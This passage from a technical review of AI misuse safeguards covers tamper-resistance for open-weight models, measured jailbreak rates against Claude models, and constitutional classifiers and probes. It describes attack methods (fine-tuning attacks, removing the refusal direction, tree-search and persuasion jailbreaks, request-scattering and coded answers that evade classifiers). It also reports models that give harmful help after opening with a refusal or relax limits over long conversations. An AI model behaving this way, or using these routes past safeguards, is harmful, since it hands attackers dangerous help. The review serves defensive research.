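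Filtering is also limited in the kinds of harm it can prevent. Earlier studies filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can stop a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not from picking up tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which need no special knowledge. Their explanation fits the results so far, but they haven't tested it directly.

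### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on labelling an enormous number of documents correctly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Raising the threshold for flagging documents would keep more harmless text but let more hazardous text through.

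Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the dangerous text but controls which weights learn from it. The developer sets aside a small part of the model for the dangerous subject and deletes that part after training. The original version blocks gradients as they pass back through the activations, which also disturbs the training of other weights. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted updates. It treats text differently according to its label:

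| Label | What happens in training | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | The whole model reads the text, but updates outside the removable part are discarded | Removable part only |
| Harmless | The removable part is set to zero | The rest of the model |
| Uncertain | Ordinary training | All |

Training on harmless text with the removable part switched off teaches the rest of the model to work without that part. This method handles uncertain text better than filtering does, because once the removable part has begun to specialise, unlabelled dangerous text tends to update it more than the rest of the model.

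To measure how much knowledge still leaks, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

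They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia. The method needed 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. To bring the model's predictions on biology text back to the level of an unfiltered model, an attacker needed:

- 13 million tokens of biology after RMU;
- 85 million after filtering out biology articles;
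- 92 million after filtering out biology and related subjects;
- 92 million after selective gradient masking.

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. After masking, the attacker had to use about two-thirds of that amount, which looks much more like teaching the subject again than uncovering existing knowledge. Part of the resistance may come from the masked model's slightly poorer general performance. A filtered model with the same general performance relearned at a similar rate in the later stages.

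These models are too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the experiment can't show whether masking would remove dangerous abilities from a frontier model. If it would, one training run would give the developer two models, a complete one for vetted researchers and a safer one for everyone else.

The method also has to be used from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that had already finished pretraining. Gradient masking alone left a WMDP score of 68.4% after deletion, because it controls where new knowledge goes but doesn't move knowledge already in the model. With two further mechanisms to push the old knowledge out, deletion still left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the biology score, which a separate cleanup step then removed.

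### Distilling an unlearned model

Developers who have already trained a model could use unlearning to suppress its dangerous knowledge and then distil it into a new model. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a student starting from random weights learns the teacher's outward behaviour without acquiring the suppressed knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights.

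Researchers trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs almost matched. With a little retraining, the bilingual model quickly regained its Korean. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while one still has knowledge in its weights that the other lacks.

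In practice, no ideal teacher exists, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers. Training a student from scratch is expensive, however, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

θ = (1 − α)θᵤ + αβ*N*,

where θᵤ is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. More damage gives more protection but takes longer to repair.

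At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This was tested on models with about 100 million weights, removing either Korean or multiplication and division. On WMDP, a milder setting was used with Gemma 2 2B. The model relearned the removed knowledge more slowly but scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

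Developers would struggle to justify spending most of the pretraining budget again on a frontier model. But many already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they would only need to add an unlearning step before distillation.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended adversarial training to attacks on the weights. Their method, TAR, looks for the weights θ that minimise

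λ₁ × average over attacks of *L*₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *L*₂(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after an attacker has fine-tuned it, *L*₁ is high if that attacked model has become dangerous, and *L*₂ is high if the released model has become less useful. Fan and colleagues' flatness training imitates the attacker with a single small step, whereas TAR simulates whole runs:

1. The developer starts with a model that has already had unlearning or refusal training.
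2. The program fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
3. It works out which change to the attacked copy's weights would make the copy safer, and applies that change to the original model. This is an approximation, because tracing the exact effect of the original weights through all 64 steps would be too expensive.
4. It repeats this with different attacks, 750 times for hazardous knowledge, while training on harmless text to keep the model useful.

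The choice of *L*₁ mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next word than by making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. Maximising uncertainty eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated run. Models trained to maximise error produced huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered.

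They tested Llama 3 8B against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and the WMDP scores after the attacks are averages over all 26.

| Method | General knowledge | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

After correction for guessing, the attacked TAR model scored about 14%, compared with 53% for RMU and 61% for the undefended model. But TAR lowered the model's general-knowledge score by almost 13 points even before any attack. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also lowered the conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

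The average over attacks also hides some failures. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that protection varied with the attacker's method and settings, especially when these differed from the rehearsed ones. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later warned against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state, and urged researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threats. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, partly because two other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. The five defended models that Hossain and colleagues broke also included a published TAR model.

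An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and another defence, SEAM, which trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities. Instead of fine-tuning, they removed the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. They counted a harmful request as successful if any of up to 96 versions of the attack worked. On the BeaverTails benchmark, the share of successful requests rose from 13% to 85% for ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

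TAR therefore protected against an attack it had not been trained against, but how much is uncertain. On another benchmark, AdvBench, the attack succeeded on more than 60% of requests. On HarmBench, Kuo and colleagues report both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test. Adding this attack to the training reduced its success by only 10% to 20%.

### Safety pretraining

Developers can also rewrite unwanted text instead of filtering it out. Maini and colleagues did this for SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages for risk, rewrote moderately unsafe ones to add context, and turned the worst into educational articles or conversations that end in refusals. The model was therefore trained on examples of refusal throughout pretraining, long before ordinary safety training would begin.

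Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, published in October, tested whether another model could inherit the result. They used SafeLM as a teacher and an ordinary model, SmolLM2, as the student. The student writes an answer, and training then minimises

Σ KL(*p*ₗ ‖ *q*ₗ),

where *p*ₗ and *q*ₗ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token at position *l* of the student's answer. Because the teacher scores what the student actually writes, it can correct unsafe continuations that it would never have written itself. Additional training on ordinary conversations keeps the student useful.

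All the models in the table also had ordinary safety training. The attack figures are the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over four benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems. The last column shows average accuracy on four general tests.

| Model | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.42 |
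| SmolLM2, safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.00 |
| SmolLM2, taught on SafeLM's answers | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.51 |
| SmolLM2, taught on its own answers | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.20 |

Before fine-tuning, the two taught students looked equally safe, so an ordinary safety test would not have distinguished them. SafeLM's own robustness came with a large loss of capability. It scored 26.56% on MMLU, barely above chance, and a model that weak would be of little use to anyone, including an attacker. The best student kept much of the robustness without that loss.

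The benefit was smaller for larger models of a different family. After the same fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 11.86% of the time when taught by SafeLM, compared with 16.66% with safety training alone. The benefit also shrank when the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. On a separate set of unsafe questions, SmolLM2 taught by SafeLM gave harmful answers 51.0% of the time after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, compared with 57.4% with safety training alone. When 20% of the data was harmful, the benefit disappeared. SafeLM itself gave harmful answers only 23.2% of the time at that level, so SmolLM2 had not acquired all of its teacher's resistance.

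Shang and colleagues also used a Deep Ignorance model as a teacher to make Zephyr 7B unlearn hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on mathematics then raised Zephyr's WMDP score from 31.32% to 31.97%, whereas the same fine-tuning after unlearning with RMU raised it from 28.07% to 36.25%. This is encouraging for developers who can't afford to pretrain again, but mathematics problems are a much weaker test than the biology papers O'Brien and colleagues used.

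### What an attacker must spend

The table compares the cost to the developer with the cost to the attacker.

| Method | Cost to the developer | What it took to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Part of normal training | 10 examples, under $0.20 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| TAR | Hundreds of simulated attacks and a less useful model | A well-chosen fine-tuning attack, or in some cases no fine-tuning |
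| Teaching by SafeLM | Distillation from an existing model | Fine-tuning data that was about 20% harmful (1.7 billion weights) |
| Unlearning, then distillation | 60–80% of the cost of retraining | About as much as for perfectly filtered data (100 million weights) |
| Selective gradient masking | 5–6% more computation | 92 million tokens of biology (254 million weights) |
| Data filtering | Under 1% more computation | More than 300 million tokens (6.9 billion weights) |

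The models and tests differ too much for the figures to give an exact ranking. But only the bottom three methods require the attacker to supply missing knowledge rather than just uncover it. The attacker has to collect a large body of good text on a dangerous subject, which is harder than renting two processors for a day. Filtering also costs the least of the three if the developer decides on it before pretraining, but adding it afterwards means repeating pretraining from the start.

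Filtering makes misuse harder only when the harm requires specialist knowledge. A model needs no rare facts to write a scam email or harass someone, and a developer can't filter out everything that helps with those tasks without ruining the model. For such requests, an open-weight model still relies on its training to refuse, and Hossain and colleagues found no model that kept refusing under all their attacks.

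## How often safety-trained models still give harmful help

A closed model's refusals only have to withstand what people type, but they still fail at a measurable rate, even when people ask plainly.

### Plain requests

Anthropic published the results below with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. That was the newest Fable model until Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. The harmless response rate is the share of clearly harmful prompts for which the answer did not help with the harm. Anthropic measured over-refusal with sensitive but legitimate prompts.

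Anthropic tested each model in two settings. One was the API, which other companies use to build on the model, with no system prompt. The other was claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, with its usual system prompt. Neither setting included Anthropic's other production safeguards. The rows are in order of the models' system card dates, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | System card (2026) | Harmless, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
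|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 97.09 | – | 0.03 | – |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 96.94 | 99.54 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 96.67 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 94.67 | 99.53 | 0 | 0.34 |

Fable 5.1 gave some harmful help on 5.33% of the harmful prompts through the API and on 0.47% on claude.ai. Both tests used the same weights, but claude.ai adds written instructions. The 99.53% of prompts that got no harmful help on claude.ai therefore reflects training and instructions together, and the API's 94.67% is the better estimate of what training achieves alone. With the instructions, over-refusal rose only from 0 to 0.34%. Companies that use the API have to write their own instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to do so.

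Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal substances, and smaller parts came from requests about disordered eating and targeted violence. Typically the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection, then described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately grades these answers strictly, and many that it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use. A drug charity might give some of the same advice, so 5.33% probably overstates the share of answers that most people would call dangerous.

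Four of the five models refused less than 0.1% of the legitimate prompts through the API, so this prompt set, like XSTest before it, is now of little use for comparing their over-refusal rates.

### Long conversations

Models that handle single requests well can do much worse over a whole conversation. To test this, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user and tries to lead the tested model towards a harmful result. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

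In child safety tests, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single harmful requests through the API, but behaved appropriately in only 84% of conversations (±6 points). The four other models scored between 86% and 89%, so the weakness isn't unique to this version. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 100%.

Anthropic's reviewers found that failures across subjects came from the model helping before it had established what the user wanted, or relaxing a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. It was also slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to accept a pretext, such as an academic exercise that required it to speak as an extremist. It usually still withheld the most dangerous steps. In a test on influence operations, it helped write a campaign's messages but would not plan the posting schedule or the fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

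### Automated attacks on three Claude models

Anthropic's single prompts contain no jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, measured how much more an attacker gets by trying harder. It tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks without human experts and with access only to the targets' replies.

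Franco used static disguises, two automated searches (PAIR and TAP), and a persuasion attack that rewords the request once without seeing any reply. TAP, a tree search, develops several versions of a prompt at once and drops the weak ones. Only TAP and the persuasion attack covered all three models in full, so the comparison between models is based on those two.

Franco had a program score the answers during each attack, then passed every apparent success to five judge models from five companies. An answer counted as harmful if at least four judges agreed. The table gives percentages of attempts.

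| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| **Both together** | **5.76** | **2.72** | **8.19** |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66 | 4.70 | not run |
| Static disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |
| Attempts that drew any reply (first two attacks) | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Tree search, counting only replies | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
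| Persuasion, counting only replies | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

An attempt here means one attack on one request, so a tree search counts as one attempt no matter how many prompts it sends. The combined row counts two attempts per request. For Fable 5.1, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded must be between 8.8% and 16.4%, depending on how often both attacks succeeded on the same request.

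Static disguises now almost never work on the two models tested with them, though Wei and colleagues found them far more effective against GPT-4 in 2023. Against Opus 4.8, six kinds of disguise succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts. Changing the apparent purpose of the request still works, and is harder to train against because the same purpose may be genuine in another conversation.

The three models were weak in different categories. With the two main attacks combined, Opus 4.8 gave harmful help in 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware, where both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 gave harmful help in 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation and 31.7% about white-collar crime. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company can therefore learn little about the risk in its own line of business from an average over ten categories.

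### How far to trust the comparison

The most surprising result is that the newest model did worst. This may be partly because Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round, using a newer attacking model. The program that steered the tree search had also changed.

Franco gives three reasons to think the change of attacking model doesn't fully explain the results. First, a stronger attacker should raise all the success rates by a similar factor, but the rate for persuasion rose far more than the rate for tree search. Second, tree search succeeded about half as often on child safety as it had against Fable 5 (5.5%, down from 10.2%), and a stronger attacker shouldn't lower the success rate. Third, the two attacking models are similar in size and come from the same family.

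The first reason is weaker than it looks. A persuasion attack gets no feedback, so its success depends entirely on how well the attacking model writes, and a newer model may well write better. Better child-safety training could have reduced failures in that area while a stronger attacker increased them in the others. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

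A second difficulty is that Fable 5 returned nothing to almost half of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. If we count only actual replies, tree search does about equally well against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage under that attack came from empty replies. Large differences remain under persuasion.

The Fable models may have left prompts unanswered because of a separate filter rather than their training. They have extra safeguards that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Franco reached the models through an ordinary hosted service. Either a filter or better training could explain why both Fable models had so few cybersecurity failures (0.28% and 1.17%, against 9.24% for Opus 4.8), and the results can't separate the two. Counting only the replies doesn't fully correct for this, because each model replied to a different set of prompts,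 and the ones it left unanswered may have been the most dangerous.

The judging is more reliable, since Fable 5 had the lowest rate whether Franco required one judge or all five to call an answer harmful. When all five had to agree, the rates were 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. The order of the other two models depends on the threshold, because Opus 4.8 had the highest rate when one or two votes were enough. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand. In a small sample of Fable 5.1 answers that all five judges had called harmful, about a fifth opened by refusing or by framing the answer as educational, then gave the harmful content anyway. Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own tests. A judge who read only the first lines would have marked those answers as refusals.

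The study included no harmless requests, so it measures only how often models give harmful help. It can't show whether Fable 5 also stayed silent when users made legitimate requests.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If independent tries each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model gives harmful help on 1% of tries, the chance that it does so at least once in a hundred independent tries is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, a developer would have to reduce the rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

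Independence is a strong assumption, however, because it means that a request that has failed 50 times is as likely to succeed on the next try as on the first. The table compares this with the opposite extreme, in which a few requests succeed easily and the rest never succeed. Both cases have a 1% success rate on the first try.

| Tries per request | Every request has a 1% chance on each try | 2% of requests have a 50% chance, the rest have none |
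|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.75% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.0% |

One of these two models is far safer against a persistent attacker, but a single-try test can't distinguish them. Recording which try succeeds reveals the difference, because over three tries, the first try accounts for 34% of all successes with the first model and 57% with the second.

Franco's tree searches had up to three steps. The first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 (52%) and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1 (54%). These percentages are approximate, especially for Fable 5, because the totals differ from the 393 and 685 successes that the judges confirmed. Later steps should have been more productive, since the attacker could learn from earlier refusals. Evidently, the model resists some requests much better than others, and persisting with one method soon becomes less productive.

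More generally, if the average success rate on the first try is fixed, any variation between requests lowers the share that will have succeeded after many tries. So the 63% is an upper limit as long as the average stays at 1% and no try makes use of earlier ones.

Real attackers can escape that limit in two ways. They can switch methods, since a request that fails with one kind of attack may succeed with another, as all 32 of Wei and colleagues' requests eventually did. They can also build on earlier turns in a conversation. Fable 5.1 failed on 0.10% of single child-safety requests. If each turn of a conversation carried that same risk independently, it would take about 174 turns for the chance of a failure to reach 16%. Anthropic's simulated users reached 16% in ordinary test conversations. The scenarios and grading differ from those for single requests, so the comparison is inexact, but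 the gap is too large for repetition alone to explain.

A developer can estimate the total number of harmful answers without knowing whether the failures are independent. If users sent a million harmful requests like those in Anthropic's test, a 0.47% failure rate would mean 4,700 harmful answers on average.

### Whether some failure is unavoidable

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a developer who makes bad behaviour rare has not made the model safe, because some prompt will still bring it out. They treat the model's probability for any text as a mixture of two components:

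P(text) = α*P*₋(text) + (1 − α)*P*₊(text).

*P*₋ behaves badly, *P*₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. The proof needs three main assumptions:

- α is above zero, so training has reduced the bad component without removing it;
- the bad component goes on behaving badly whatever the prompt;
- the two components stay distinguishable, so that each sentence typical of *P*₋ is more probable under *P*₋ than under *P*₊, by at least β on average in log-probability.

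The argument then runs as follows.

1. After a prompt *s*, the model is still a mixture, but the bad component has a new weight *w*. By Bayes' rule, *w*/(1 − *w*) = α/(1 − α) × *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*).
2. The attacker fills the prompt with text that the bad component would be likely to write. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of that component by about *e*^β.
3. After enough sentences, *w* is close to 1, however small α was, and the model answers almost as the bad component would.

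To reduce the good component's share to ε, the attacker needs roughly

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε)) / β

sentences. Suppose α is one in a million and β is 2. Ten sentences are then enough to give the bad component 99% of the weight. If further training made α ten times smaller, the attacker would need only about one more sentence. The logarithm explains why a model can improve enormously on ordinary tests and hardly at all against this kind of attack.

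Wolf and colleagues also suggest that preference training could make the problem worse by separating good and bad behaviour more sharply. That would raise β, and in the example, a β of 4 would halve the prompt's length.

This conclusion goes further than the theorem about refusal-escape directions, which allows for partial suppression. It also fits some of the failures described earlier. A prefilled harmful opening, or a record in which the model seems to have already been sabotaging research, is evidence that the bad component is producing the text, so the model continues in the same way.

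The second assumption is the most doubtful. Almost any model can be written as a mixture of some kind, but one part of it won't necessarily behave badly after every possible prompt. Qi and colleagues' recovery training is in effect an attempt to make this assumption false, and its partial success shows that developers can influence whether it holds. The third assumption could fail too. If both components responded to a long harmful prompt in the same way, making the prompt longer would not shift the model toward either one.

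Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists. An attacker still has to find it without sampling text from the bad component directly, though an uncensored open-weight model may be a fair substitute. The prompt also has to fit within the model's input limit.

Developers usually reply that models don't need perfect resistance if attacks take more effort than they are worth. OpenAI takes this view of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic takes a similar approach when it grades jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks they work on, how much human effort they need, and how easily someone could discover them. A prompt that takes an expert a month to find and gets the model to comply with one minor request would rank low in severity on all four, even though its existence confirms the theorem.

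This reply is sound, but it means that a model's safety depends on how much money and effort an attack takes, and some of the measurements are discouraging. The persuasion attack in Franco's study needed no expert, only one rewording by a free model, and it succeeded on 7.63% of attempts against Fable 5.1. Franco gave up the PAIR attacks on that model because they cost too much, but the plan covered thousands of requests, and a criminal may care about only one. It is less clear what the attacker gained. The judges marked answers only as harmful or not, so an insult counted as much as a working fraud, and they didn't consider whether an answer offered anything that a search engine wouldn't.

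### No steady improvement

Newer models aren't reliably safer. In Anthropic's table, every release after June has a lower harmless response rate through the API than the one before. The first few differences are small and the models belong to different product lines, but the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is larger than the margins of error. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, released later in September, had a slightly lower rate than Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal substances. In conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent using software, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

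Fable 5.1's increase in harmful answers seems more likely to come from a change in how the model handles harm reduction, as Anthropic's account of the failures suggests, than from a decision to accept more of them in exchange for fewer needless refusals. The published figures give little support for such a trade-off, since Fable 5 was already refusing only 0.01% of the legitimate prompts through the API.

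OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show that a model can improve greatly between versions when its developer trains specifically against jailbreaks. But the figures for Claude show that newer or more capable models don't automatically improve in this way, and that a gain in one area can come with a loss in another. Under tree-search attacks, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help less often than Fable 5 on child safety but far more often on fraud and manipulation.

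A safety result therefore applies only to one version of a model in one setting. Developers have to repeat the tests in every category each time they change the weights, and they can't plan on the next version needing fewer other protections. The same applies to their customers. A company that moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 through the API, with no system prompt or other safeguards, could expect the share of plain harmful requests that got some help to rise from 3.06% to 5.33%.

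## What safeguards at the time of use add

Anthropic measured those failure rates without the safeguards it normally uses with its models. A company that runs its own model can check requests and answers during use, and these test-time safeguards cover several gaps that training leaves.

A classifier is a separate model that checks prompts, answers or both, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between following instructions and refusing. A classifier doesn't have to follow the user's instructions, so an attacker needs another way past it. A probe is a simple formula applied to the assistant's activations. Some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing even though its activations still indicate that the request is harmful, and a probe can detect this so that the answer is blocked.

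Longer reasoning can help a model work out what a disguised request means, but it does so reliably only after training such as deliberative alignment. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same words, so the company needs account checks to find out who is asking.

Classifiers and probes can also assess each new answer in the context of the whole conversation, which is useful because models sometimes become less strict as a conversation goes on. A developer can retrain a classifier in days or weeks without changing the assistant's weights.

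### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains such filters from written rules.

1. The researchers write a constitution that lists permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Programs then translate them, paraphrase them and disguise them with known jailbreaks.
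3. One classifier learns to judge prompts. Another reads the answer as the assistant writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

To cover a new danger, the researchers change the rules and generate new training data.

The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful requests in a subject. A criminal who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers, so getting just one is of little use. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

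A later version of the classifiers was more usable. It raised the refusal rate on claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, which means it stopped about 95% of the attacks that had got past the model's own training. Anthropic also reports that one participant in its bug bounty found a universal jailbreak.

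Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could evade safeguards that judge prompts and answers separately. They could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to answer in a code that could be understood only with the prompt. Like many earlier jailbreaks, these tricks made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce its capability less.

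The researchers first replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the whole exchange. This was more expensive, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final system, a probe does this first check. It calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations from every layer, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researchers average the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one alarming word doesn't stop an answer. The assistant has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. For a model with 27 billion weights, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

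The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
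| Whole-exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, and Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% of the computation needed to run the model. The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The vulnerability counts are also very small. At the first system's rate, attackers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

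Skilled attackers have beaten classifiers too, including the two-classifier version in the third row, although it took them substantial effort and automated tools.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks, and that an attack has to get past both. If their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks get through. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the second safeguard adds nothing and 5% get through. In between, the share is

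*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the misses. Even a correlation of 0.5 raises the share from 0.25% to 2.6%, so it matters a great deal whether the layers fail on the same attacks.

Layers that examine different things are less likely to fail together. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the two classifiers needed more compute.

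The order of the checks also matters. In Anthropic's final system, the classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attack escapes if either of them misses it. If each independently missed 5% of attacks, 9.75% would get through. The probe therefore has to flag exchanges very readily. It flagged about 5.5% of ordinary traffic, and the system refused fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged exchanges. This design mainly saves money and reduces false refusals. When either of two safeguards can block a request by itself, false refusals add up, so two that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests can together block up to 2%.

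All these calculations apply to a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who can keep trying will look for attacks that both layers miss, and a developer can't predict from the average miss rate how long that search will take.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

A company can rely heavily on these safeguards when it decides who can use a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and offered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request in a restricted area, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

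Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test based on an old version of Firefox. Anthropic did not report such scores for Fable 5.1, because its classifiers consistently blocked the tests and Opus 4.8 handled the tasks instead. The public model's weights therefore contain almost all the capability needed for those attacks, and the classifiers are the main safeguard preventing users from accessing it.

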